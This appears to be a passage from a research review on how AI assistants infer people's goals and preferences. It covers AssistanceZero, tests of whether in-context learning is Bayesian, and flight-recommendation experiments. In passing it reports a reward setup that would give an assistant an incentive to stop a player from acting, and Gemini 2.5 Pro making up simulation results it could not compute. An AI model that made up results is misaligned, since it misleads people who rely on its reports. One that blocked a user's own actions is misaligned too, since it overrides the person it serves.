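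Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, explain how a transformer could carry out this calculation. They study Gaussian process regression, a standard Bayesian method for fitting smooth curves, and construct weights that make each layer perform one step of an iterative solver. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers L, as e^(−(1 − ρ)L), where ρ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the data. With ρ = 0.8, this factor is 0.09 for 12 layers and 0.008 for 24. The best-known networks of this kind, the TabPFN series for data in tables, have also gained layers. Version 2 had 12, while TabPFN-2.5 and TabPFN-3 have 18 or 24 and are markedly more accurate.

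These networks can also handle more data than they trained on. TabPFN version 2 trained on data sets of up to 2,048 examples but remained competitive with up to 10,000. Kang and colleagues show that much larger data sets are inherently harder to handle, though extra layers help. They also compared a prior-data fitted network with a Gaussian process on house prices in Sacramento. The predictions agreed closely except in areas with no nearby sales, where they depend most on the prior.

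The same design can learn people's preferences. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), a transformer receives a set of comparisons made by one type of person and predicts which of two new responses that type of person would choose. Unlike MAVRL, it adapts to a new type of person without retraining.

### From beliefs to actions

Meta-learning can also train a policy, and the policy depends on the training signal. In one of two versions that Ortega and colleagues describe, the network imitates experts who know θ. It learns to choose each action with the posterior probability that an expert would take it, which amounts to posterior sampling (also known as Thompson sampling), so in the drinks problem it never asks. *Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses this method to search for the maximum of an unknown function. Its network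 trains on random functions to predict where each one is highest.

In the other version, the network learns from reward and keeps its memory throughout the task. The best such policy is Bayes-optimal, so in the drinks problem it would ask. But no expert can demonstrate this policy, so the network has to discover it by trial and error.

Zintgraf and colleagues' variBAD was an early attempt to make this easier by training a network to maintain an approximate belief. One successor, *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026), adds planning. Part of its network turns the history into a simplified distribution over possible MDPs, which the policy uses as its belief. During training, a planner simulates possible futures to find better actions for the policy to imitate. In tests on optimising unknown functions and on a grid world with uncertain rewards, the network needed less experience and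 less training time when the planner was given more computation. The belief carries over between episodes and resets only when the underlying task changes, which would suit an assistant that helps the same person many times. In these experiments, however, the agent learned from its own rewards and did not have to interpret a person's behaviour.

### AssistanceZero

The largest test of amortized inference in an assistance game is AssistanceZero, the Minecraft building assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained. The player can see a blueprint of the house, but the assistant can't. Each can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which gives over 20,000 possible actions. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and an incorrect one loses 1. People built the houses for an earlier study, and Laidlaw and colleagues kept some out of training for the tests.

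Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that directly adjusts a policy to favor actions that led to more reward. Using PPO with a recurrent network is the reward-based version of meta-learning, so in theory the best policy it could find would be Bayes-optimal. In practice, the assistant built nothing useful. They think the reward signal was too noisy. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

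AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. It uses one recurrent network with four outputs, or heads:

- The policy head suggests assistant actions.
- The value head estimates the total future reward.
- The reward head predicts the house, as a probability for each type of block in each position.
- The human-action head predicts what the player will do next.

The loss for the reward head is the amortized loss, −log q(θ | history), plus a penalty that keeps the head from overfitting to the houses it was trained on most recently.

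The assistant chooses actions with a tree search like the one in AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess. Each simulation works as follows:

1. Choose an assistant action, favouring those that have a high estimated value, that the policy head recommends or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw the player's action from the human-action head.
3. Work out the new state, and estimate the reward by averaging over the houses that the reward head predicts.
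4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a new history, then use the value head to estimate the remaining reward.

The policy head then learns to imitate the search's choices. The search resembles POMCP, but it doesn't need a set of particles, because running the network on a simulated history gives an updated belief.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant on 1,000 episodes with a simulated player.

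| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the player | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, recurrent | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The best version of PPO counted only the reward from the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because it gives the assistant an incentive to stop the player from acting so that it can do the work itself. Also training PPO to predict the house did not improve on this result, so goal prediction alone does not explain AssistanceZero's advantage.

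Switching off the search during the test made no difference. This suggests that the policy head had already learned what the search could contribute, and that the network had therefore amortized the planning as well as the inference. However, the tests used only 20 simulations per action, compared with 100 in training, so a longer search might still have helped.

Sixteen people also built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with the expert. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation assistant's at 1.7, and the expert's at 4.0. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of blocks they had to place or break. Participants were impressed that it responded to corrections by breaking other wrong blocks itself after a player had broken one or two. The imitation assistant was a fairly weak baseline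 because the final stage of its training used only nine recorded episodes of the expert's help.

### How AssistanceZero simplifies the problem

The reward head avoids the sum over 10⁴⁰⁰ houses by predicting each block separately. Suppose a roof of 100 blocks is either all stone or all wood, with equal probability. The reward head would give each block a 50% chance of being stone. Treating the blocks as independent would then give an all-stone roof a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, when the true probability is one half.

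This simplification does little harm in Minecraft because the reward is a sum over blocks. The expected reward for placing a stone block depends only on the probability that stone belongs in that position. When the player places the first stone block, the network processes the new history and can raise the probability of stone for the whole roof. The simplification would do more harm if the reward depended on getting everything right together. A programming assistant that mixed parts of two good designs, for example, might produce a program that doesn't run.

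The likelihood is also learned. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 episodes and compared several models of how people play. They scored each model by cross-entropy, which is lower when the model predicts people's actions better. For people building alone, a reinforcement learning model that approximates Boltzmann choice scored 12.2, while a network trained to imitate the recordings scored 1.9. But the imitation network built too slowly, finishing 41% of a house in ten minutes when real people finished 80%. Combined with tree search, it finished 75% and scored 2.0, and they used this combined model to train the assistant for the human study.

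The experiments measured how well the assistant helped, not whether its probabilities were accurate. They also did not test whether it would ask questions, because the game has no action for asking.

### Whether training in advance avoids the hardness results

Amortization moves most of the computation into training, but the finished network still has to turn evidence into an answer quickly. In the party example, records of which parties a woman attends can encode any 3-SAT formula. A polynomial-size network that gave accurate posteriors for every possible record could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem of a given length in polynomial time. P ≠ NP alone does not rule out such a network, because training could take any amount of time. But most complexity theorists believe that no family of polynomial-size circuits solves 3-SAT, and if they are right, no amount of training could produce the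 network.

A similar limit applies to policies. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that optimal POMDP policies do not always have descriptions of polynomial length, unless PSPACE collapses to a much smaller class. The result of Golowich and colleagues mentioned earlier extends this to nearly optimal policies, and it rules out even quasipolynomial descriptions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

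1. Suppose every POMDP had a nearly optimal policy with a short description.
2. Anyone could then prove that a high reward is achievable by supplying the description.
3. A sceptic could check the proof by simulating the policy many times and averaging the rewards.
4. Deciding whether a POMDP's best reward is high or clearly lower is PSPACE-hard, so every problem in PSPACE would have short proofs that are quick to check in this way.

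This would make a whole hierarchy of complexity classes collapse to its second level, which few researchers expect.

A trained network is a description in this sense. Its weights are the text, and running it is the quick procedure that turns the text and a history into an action. So if the hierarchy does not collapse, some POMDPs have no nearly optimal policy that fits into a network of reasonable size, however much data and computing power go into training it. A large memory for past events would not help, because the description also has to specify how to respond to them.

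The limit also applies to exactly optimal policies for Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal problems, in which the assistant can guarantee a reward of 1 only if a quantified formula is true. If short optimal policies always existed, the formula would be true exactly when some short policy succeeded against every sequence of coin tosses. Every problem in PSPACE would then reduce to a question with only one "there exists" and one "for all". Golowich and colleagues' result for nearly optimal policies concerns POMDPs in general and does not settle the case in which only a fixed goal is hidden.

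They also show that observable POMDPs always have nearly optimal policies with descriptions of quasipolynomial size. Ortega and colleagues note that the number of different responses a network has to learn grows exponentially with the length of the history in the worst case. It can grow much more slowly when many histories call for the same response, such as when only the counts matter.

Amortization relies on structure in the training distribution that a network can exploit. Simulating the data is not enough. For example, suppose θ is an encryption key and D is a known message encrypted with it. A designer could easily simulate millions of (θ, D) pairs, but if the cipher is secure, no network of practical size would learn to recover the key.

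AssistanceZero trained on about 8 million steps of play, so it encountered a negligible fraction of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Nearly all of those goals are random jumbles of blocks, which no assistant could predict from a few human actions. But people build houses with flat walls and regular roofs, so the first part of a house reveals a lot about the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues' human study shows that the assistant can work even when real players differ somewhat from its model of people. The houses in the study came from the same collection as the training examples, so it provides no evidence about how the assistant would handle an unusual goal, such as building a ship.

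## Whether in-context learning is Bayesian inference

AssistanceZero learned to infer goals because its designers built training tasks for that purpose. Developers at first train large language models only to predict text, yet these models can learn a new task from a few examples in their input, with no change to their weights. If this in-context learning is Bayesian inference, developers already have a general, low-compute way to update on evidence, including evidence about what people want.

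### The implicit-Bayes hypothesis

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the observation that a document usually keeps to one pattern. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. They call whatever fixes the pattern a concept. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out the concept from the words so far. If the training text is a mixture of documents from many concepts, and the model predicts it perfectly, then its predictions must equal

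P(next word | text) = Σ P(concept | text) P(next word | concept, text)

This is the identity that Ortega and colleagues used for meta-learning, with concepts in place of tasks.

Suppose a prompt states that Einstein was German and Gandhi was Indian, and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. The model should assign most of its posterior to the biography concept and continue with "Polish". But the prompt is unusual text, because biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still finds the right concept with enough examples, provided that each example gives more evidence for that concept than the unnatural joins can take away. For instance, if each example favours the right concept over any other by 3 bits on average, and each join can reduce that evidence by at most 2 bits, the right concept gains at least 1 bit per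 example on average, so ten examples favour it by about a thousand to one. If each join could reduce the evidence by 4 bits, the theorem would not guarantee that the model finds the right concept.

The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurs in that distribution. It therefore describes an ideal predictor that real models may not match. When Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text, the larger ones learned better in context even when they were no better at predicting the training text, which the theory does not explain.

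### Matching, coherence and representation

Calling a model Bayesian can mean that its predictions match those of a Bayesian with a known prior and likelihood. In the earlier coin example, a model meets this definition if it gives heads a probability of 2/3 after seven heads in ten tosses, and also matches the Bayesian's predictions after other results.

A weaker claim is that the model's predictions cohere with one another. Testing this requires comparing several predictions, since a model that outputs 0.57 may just have a prior that favours fair coins. A Bayesian who assigns 2/3 to heads on the next toss will assign 9/13 to heads on the following toss if the next one lands heads, and 8/13 if it lands tails. Weighted by the probabilities of those two outcomes, the updated predictions average to 2/3, because imagining a toss provides no evidence.

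A single prediction cannot establish the further claim that the model represents a posterior internally. The probability of heads is 0.5 both for a coin known to be fair and for a trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. One toss would show which kind of trick coin it is but would reveal nothing new about the fair coin. An assistant that had only the number 0.5 could not tell these cases apart, so it could not tell whether a question was worth asking.

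### Small transformers trained on known tasks

Researchers can test whether a model exactly matches Bayesian inference when they write the training tasks themselves. In *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) trained transformers on linear regression problems in which each output was a weighted sum of ten inputs. The weights changed between prompts. The first was 3 in half of the prompts and −3 in the other half, and the other nine were drawn from a bell curve. An exact Bayesian initially gives 3 and −3 equal probability and becomes more certain of the first weight with each example.

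The transformer's errors almost exactly matched the Bayesian's, however many examples it was given. Panwar and colleagues also worked out which weights the transformer was implicitly using, by collecting its predictions for 20 new inputs and solving for the weights that would produce them. These were nearly identical to the Bayesian's weights. In another experiment, they found that a transformer was biased toward smooth functions in context only if smooth functions had been more common in its training, as a Bayesian would be.

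These transformers had an unlimited supply of training tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) limited the supply to M tasks, each defined by a different set of eight weights. It compared the transformer with two Bayesian predictors. One had a narrow prior that covered only the M training tasks. The other had a bell-curve prior over all possible weights, which makes its predictions the same as those of ridge regression, a standard method. The training objective favours the narrow prior because no other tasks occur in training.

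With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the Bayesian with the narrow prior and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training data per task made the transformer behave more like the narrow Bayesian, but above it, more data made it behave more like ridge regression, even though this raised its training loss. Above the threshold, it could also solve new tasks almost optimally. Raventós and colleagues called this non-Bayesian because a Bayesian whose prior was the training distribution would not behave this way. Too little training did not seem to be the cause, because quadrupling the training time of a smaller transformer did not change its threshold.

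Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, argue that both kinds of behaviour are Bayesian, with different priors. In one of their three settings, each task is an urn of coloured balls and the transformer predicts the next draw. A memorising predictor keeps a probability for each urn that appeared in training. A generalising predictor counts the colours drawn so far and adds a small constant to each count, much as (h + 1)/(n + 2) does for coins. It is simpler, but it predicts the training data less well. Wurgaft and colleagues model the balance between the two as

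log odds of memorising = c Nᵃ × (loss saved by memorising) − (extra complexity of memorising)

N is the amount of training, and c and a are constants, with a between 0 and 1. They estimate complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As training continues, the loss term may overtake it, and the network then switches to memorising. If a were 0.5, doubling the extra complexity of the memorising predictor would mean the switch came after four times as much training.

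A mixture of the two predictors, with three fitted constants, closely reproduced the transformers' outputs and explained 97% of their variance on regression. Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute part of the earlier result. In their experiments, even transformers trained on very varied tasks kept drifting slowly towards memorising, and wider networks memorised more.

The difference between these priors matters for value learning because a memorising predictor assigns zero probability to any kind of person absent from its training data, and no amount of evidence can change that. In the regression and urn experiments, transformers trained on moderately varied tasks handled new tasks well early in training but lost this ability as training continued. A designer also cannot easily correct the prior afterwards. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that training on many tasks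 fixes the balance between prior and evidence implicitly, with no direct way to adjust it.

### Tests of language models

Nobody knows the exact mixture of sources behind a language model's training text, so nobody can compute the predictions the model should match. Several tests instead check whether the model's predictions are coherent.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, the rule that imagined data should not change predictions on average. They gave models such as GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the results of 50 simulated coin tosses, had them continue the sequence many times, and checked whether the frequency of heads drifted. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, although GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Over 100 tosses, more models drifted.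 When the data were numbers from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a written task about symptoms and diseases.

Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly each model's uncertainty shrank as the number of tosses grew. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

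"Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian? A Martingale Perspective" concluded that it is not. The models it tested are now old, and the conclusion is narrower than it sounds. The paper tested for the martingale property, which for coin tosses requires a model to give every future toss the same probability of heads, given the tosses so far. This property holds for a Bayesian who is sure that the order of the tosses is irrelevant. A Bayesian who suspected that someone might swap the coin would expect distant tosses to be closer to fifty-fifty than the next one, and would fail the test. Any model that predicts text one word at a time defines consistent probabilities for whole sequences, so failing the test shows only that the model treats order as informative. That is a mistake for simulated coin tosses, but it is correct for much of the text that language models learn from.

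A year later, Zhang, Yang and Wang found in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) that models give older evidence less weight. They showed six small open models 100 rolls of a loaded die, or 100 numbers from a bell curve, and changed the favoured face or the mean after the fiftieth. The models' predictions resembled those of a Bayesian who raises the old posterior to a power d below 1 before each update. An observation from k steps before the latest then counts dᵏ times as much as the latest. With d = 0.9, an observation from 20 steps back counts 12% as much, and the total weight of all observations never exceeds that of ten new ones. The best-fitting d was below 1 for every model, and lower for models with instruction training.

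Forgetting is useful in this experiment because the old data become misleading after the change, so the experiment cannot show whether the models would also forget evidence about something that stays fixed, as θ does in most models of value learning. If they would, an assistant could lose most of the evidence it needs. The earlier example with 1,000 goals required 110 actions' worth of evidence, and with d = 0.9 an assistant would never have more than ten actions' worth.

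*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) checked each model's updates against the model's own probabilities. In one item, about a speaker's favourite novelist, the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". The paper measured the probability the model gave each novelist's name before and after the evidence, and the probability it gave the evidence after each name. If the evidence is three times as probable after "Jane Austen" as after "William Shakespeare", then by Bayes' theorem seeing the evidence should triple the model's odds of Austen over Shakespeare.

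Over 6,460 comparisons of this kind, the correlation between the expected and actual changes in log odds rose from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion parameters. Larger models generally had higher correlations within each family. But most of the updates were too small, which can happen even when the correlation is high. On the trend line for the Qwen model, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 100 multiplied them by only about 9. Imran and colleagues suspect this has to do with the evidence sentences being far less probable than the names. Noise in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the trend line. The researchers tested only pretrained models, with no later training to follow instructions or reason.

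### What could explain the errors

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that real models only approximate Bayesian inference and that small errors add up. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, it has a 22% chance of at least one error in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues anticipated this objection by emphasising short continuations and making their tests robust to outliers. Occasional errors would not explain updates that are consistently too small, although a cruder approximation might.

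The model's prior may also differ from the tester's, in which case an answer that looks wrong may be correct given the model's prior. This is unlikely to explain the coin results, because the acceptable range moved by only about 0.0001 when Falck and colleagues gave their reference Bayesian model a prior that favoured one outcome by eleven to one. Imran and colleagues avoided the problem by using each model's own prior. *AutoElicit* (2024) instead approximates the internal model behind a language model's predictions, then tests whether the predictions before and after the examples fit it.

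Finally, a model can have a good posterior that a poorly chosen question fails to reveal. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that the probability a model assigns to a string of words may not be the belief it would act on. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, show how much the way of asking matters. They asked models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, a model that assigns 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1.

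When each question had its own conversation, the models' answers allowed a Dutch book more than half the time for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When related questions shared a conversation, this happened in only 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These models could apply the rules of probability when their earlier answers were in the context, but their answers in separate conversations did not come from a single set of beliefs. This is a problem for an assistant that is supposed to learn about someone over months.

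### Supplying the prior and the likelihood

Filbry and colleagues also ran the experiment that best separates these explanations. In their ProteinWorld tasks, a model must identify an invented protein from the results of invented laboratory tests. The prompt states the prior and all the probability distributions, so a difference in priors cannot explain a wrong answer. The same model answers with its reasoning mode on and off, which shows whether extra computation helps.

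In one example, four proteins are equally likely before a test returns −1.4657. The means and variances in the prompt give this result a probability density of 0.354 for a protein called Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase, and practically zero for the other two. Xylocorein's posterior probability is therefore 0.354 / 0.366, or 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave it 0.643, which is odds of 1.8 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. With reasoning, it calculated the densities and got 0.967.

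The full test had 40 runs, each with eight possible proteins and six rounds of experiments. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the right protein a probability more than 30 percentage points below an exact Bayesian's. The three models with a reasoning mode computed nearly exact posteriors when they used it, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the exact Bayesian did.

In a harder version, the likelihood has no simple formula and has to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it could not run code, it described a simulation and made up the results. When told not to simulate, it reasoned from the average properties of each protein and wrongly ruled out two of them. When it could run code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein. The table shows its answers for one problem with four proteins.

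| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

Gemini had set up the problem correctly, with the right prior, when it made up the simulation, but it lacked the means to do the computation. The simpler problems also suggest that computation is the obstacle, but they are weaker evidence because reasoning might help partly by prompting a model to use Bayes' rule at all.

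The ProteinWorld prompt supplies the likelihoods, but an assistant would have to judge how likely a person with given wishes is to act in a given way. Filbry and colleagues tested something closer to this, using Twenty Questions about animals. They compared each model's posterior with one computed from the model's own judgments of how well each answer fitted each animal. The two diverged after a few questions when models didn't use reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

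These results provide little evidence about the hypothesis of Xie and colleagues, which concerns patterns that a model has absorbed from its training text, because invented proteins described by means and variances are not among those patterns. A model that writes out Bayes' rule and does the arithmetic is doing inference explicitly, as a person with a calculator would. It also loses some of the reduction in computation that makes amortized inference attractive. On the simple problems, the models kept rechecking correct answers for thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). The program in the hard version is ordinary Monte Carlo estimation, and it works because there are only a few proteins to score. For 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of preferences, the same hardness results apply to a language model with a code interpreter as to any other computer.

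### Looking for a posterior inside the model

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) searched for beliefs in a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads. After each sentence of a story, they had the model rate the story from 0 to 10 on emotions such as happiness, sadness and fear. A linear formula predicted these ratings well from activations recorded when the model had read the story but not the question. Emotions that were far apart in the ratings also tended to be far apart in the activations, with a correlation of 0.92. Adding a vector for happiness to the activations shifted the ratings towards happiness.

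The last result, that changing the activations also changes the ratings, is the most important because it is evidence that the model uses this information. Being able to read beliefs from a network is weaker evidence of use, since Mikulik and colleagues could do so even with some untrained networks. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops a Bayesian model that covers both this kind of intervention and learning from examples in the prompt.

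A rating of how happy a story seems is not a probability, though, and there is no correct posterior to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues examined a model's activations during a task with known probabilities. The activations fell into two clusters, one for observations before the change and one for observations after it. But a running average of recent observations would produce the same two clusters. A stronger test would use a task with a known posterior, read a whole distribution from the activations, alter that distribution, and check whether the model's later predictions change as Bayes' rule requires.

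An assistant could also keep its posterior outside the network. Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems for scientific research keep a written record of their current probabilities, which people can inspect, and carry it from one conversation to the next.

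## How well language models infer people's preferences

To infer what a particular person wants, a language model must apply Bayes' rule and also have a good likelihood, meaning an accurate estimate of how someone with given tastes would act. General tests of Bayes' rule therefore do not show how well a model infers preferences. The clearest evidence comes from a task small enough for a program to compute the exact posterior, so researchers can measure how far a model falls short of what the evidence allows.

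### A task with an exact answer

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) had language models act as flight booking assistants. In each of five rounds, the model received the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights, and recommended one. A simulated user then revealed her preferred flight.

Here θ consists of four weights, one per feature, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price means the user strongly prefers cheap flights, and 1 means she strongly prefers expensive ones. The value of a flight is the weighted sum of its features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the user always picks the flight with the highest value. Excluding the user who is indifferent to everything leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users.

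A program called the Bayesian Assistant can easily keep a probability for each possible user. It starts with equal probabilities, drops every user who would have made a different choice from the one observed, and recommends the flight that is best for the average of the remaining users' weights.

A single choice can be consistent with many different preferences. Suppose only price and duration matter, which leaves 24 possible users, and a woman picks a cheap, slow flight over an expensive, fast one. If the flights differ equally on both scales, her choice rules out only the 10 users whose weight on price is higher than their weight on duration. She may want to save money, or she may enjoy long flights.

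After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistants on 100 new sets of three flights. They also recruited 720 people to play the assistant for a sample of 48 simulated users.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
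| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

The best language model needed five rounds to reach the accuracy that the Bayesian Assistant had after one. Most of the others barely improved after the first round.

These models are now old, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy stayed about the same when Qiu and colleagues asked it to think step by step, gave it numbers instead of descriptions, or extended the conversation to 30 rounds.

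Part of Gemma's difficulty was using what it had inferred. When Qiu and colleagues asked it to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, and then calculated the best flight from those ratings, accuracy rose from 37% to 48%. When they gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's inferences about the user, its own recommendations were still right only 38% of the time.

### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

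Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on 6,240 sample conversations, ten for each possible user. In one version of the conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted, while in the other it made the same recommendations the Bayesian Assistant would have made, including the mistaken ones. Training took about an hour per model on four GPUs.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
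|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

All of these figures are for accuracy after five rounds. The models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses were 5 to 13 percentage points less accurate than the Bayesian Assistant.

Training on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations works better than training on correct answers, even though the recommendations are sometimes wrong. In principle, correct answers should also be enough, because a network that predicts them as well as possible must weight each hypothesis by its posterior probability. But they are a noisier training signal, because they depend on tastes that the evidence has not yet revealed, while the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations depend only on the evidence. After one round, the Bayesian Assistant is wrong 42% of the time, so the correct answer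 at that stage often differs from the best guess. Noise may not be the full explanation, since it should matter less with more data, and Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they trained on more examples.

What the models learned also carried over to other tasks. Gemma's accuracy on hotel recommendations was 37% with no extra training, 53% after training on correct answers about flights, and 66% after training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses about flights. The models also did well on flights with more features, up to a maximum of eight, at which there are 390,624 possible users.

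The most useful test was a shopping task with real products, where a user might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL. An exact Bayesian model of this task is difficult to write down because the possible preferences are so varied. Gemma's accuracy rose from 54% to 73% after it trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses about flights, compared with 84% after training on the shopping task directly. A designer can therefore compute exact posteriors for a small problem and use them to improve a model's performance on a problem where they are impractical to compute. The choice of teacher mattered less here, as Qwen scored 69% with the Bayesian teacher and 66% with correct answers.

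### When people are less consistent than the model assumes

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to play the user. Each person stated their preferences and then chose from five sets of flights. Every assistant was less accurate with them than with simulated users, because people's choices did not always match what they said they wanted.

With these users, the models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses did better than the Bayesian Assistant itself. The Assistant's calculation was exact, but it used the wrong likelihood because it assumed that people never make mistakes.

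*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026), a reanalysis, reports the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy when simulated users make mistakes. When one of the user's choices was random, accuracy in the fifth round fell from 81% to 68%, and when three were random, it fell to 42%. Some of this loss is unavoidable because random choices carry no information, but a likelihood that allowed for mistakes would probably reduce the loss.

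Language models make a similar mistake about people, according to *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, a 2024 study by Liu, Geng and colleagues that Tsvilodub and colleagues cite. An assistant with this bias will be too confident when it infers what people want from what they choose. In the kitchen example, the probability that the woman wants soup after she fills the kettle is 8% if β is 1. An assistant that assumed a β of 3 would put it at 0.2% and practically stop considering soup.

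### What the training changed inside the models

A model could give the same recommendations as a Bayesian without having anything like a posterior. Tsvilodub and colleagues, two of whom were on the original team, looked for a posterior in the trained models. Their main results are for Gemma 2 9B in the fifth round.

The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, and the version trained on correct answers agreed 69% of the time. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version. The shuffling result is encouraging because other small models give less weight to older evidence, which would be a mistake when θ stays fixed.

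Tsvilodub and colleagues then fitted linear formulas that predict the Bayesian Assistant's distribution over each weight from the model's activations. The average KL divergence from the correct distribution was 0.25 for the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 for the model trained on correct answers. A uniform guess would have scored between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. The model with no extra training did about as badly as a uniform guess.

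To check whether the models used this information, the researchers altered it. For example, they averaged the activations from the 500 cases in which the Bayesian Assistant was most confident that the user liked long flights, then blended this average into the activations from other conversations. They checked whether the model's recommendation changed when the Bayesian Assistant's would have changed, and otherwise stayed the same. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5. The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the other model scored 0.52. Random alterations of the same size had almost no effect.

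This is good evidence that the Bayes-trained model uses its beliefs. But the experiment made the model nearly certain about one feature and measured only its next recommendation, not whether it would then update the altered belief correctly.

A model can recommend the wrong flight because its beliefs about the user are wrong or because it uses correct beliefs poorly. To separate these causes, Tsvilodub and colleagues took the beliefs they had read from each model and calculated the best flight from them exactly. This raised the Bayes-trained model's agreement with the Bayesian Assistant by only 2 percentage points, to 86%. That model was already using its beliefs almost as well as possible, so its remaining errors came mainly from the beliefs or from errors in reading them. The exact calculation raised agreement by 9 points, to 78%, for the model trained on correct answers, which therefore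 had information about the user that it was not using.

The Bayes-trained model gave its chosen flight an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.46 for the Bayesian Assistant. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is too decisive. But the 0.46 comes from applying the Boltzmann formula to the flights' expected values with β set to 1, so it is not the probability that the flight is the right one, and a β of about 4 fit the models best. The Bayes-trained model was right about 76% of the time in the original experiment, so an average of 0.74 is not obviously too high. The model trained on correct answers was almost as confident, at 0.72, but was right only 61% of the time.

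A better measure is whether a model's uncertainty is high in the same cases as the Bayesian Assistant's. The correlation between the two was 0.61 for the Bayes-trained model and 0.30 for the other. Even the Bayes-trained model was therefore often wrong about which cases were uncertain.

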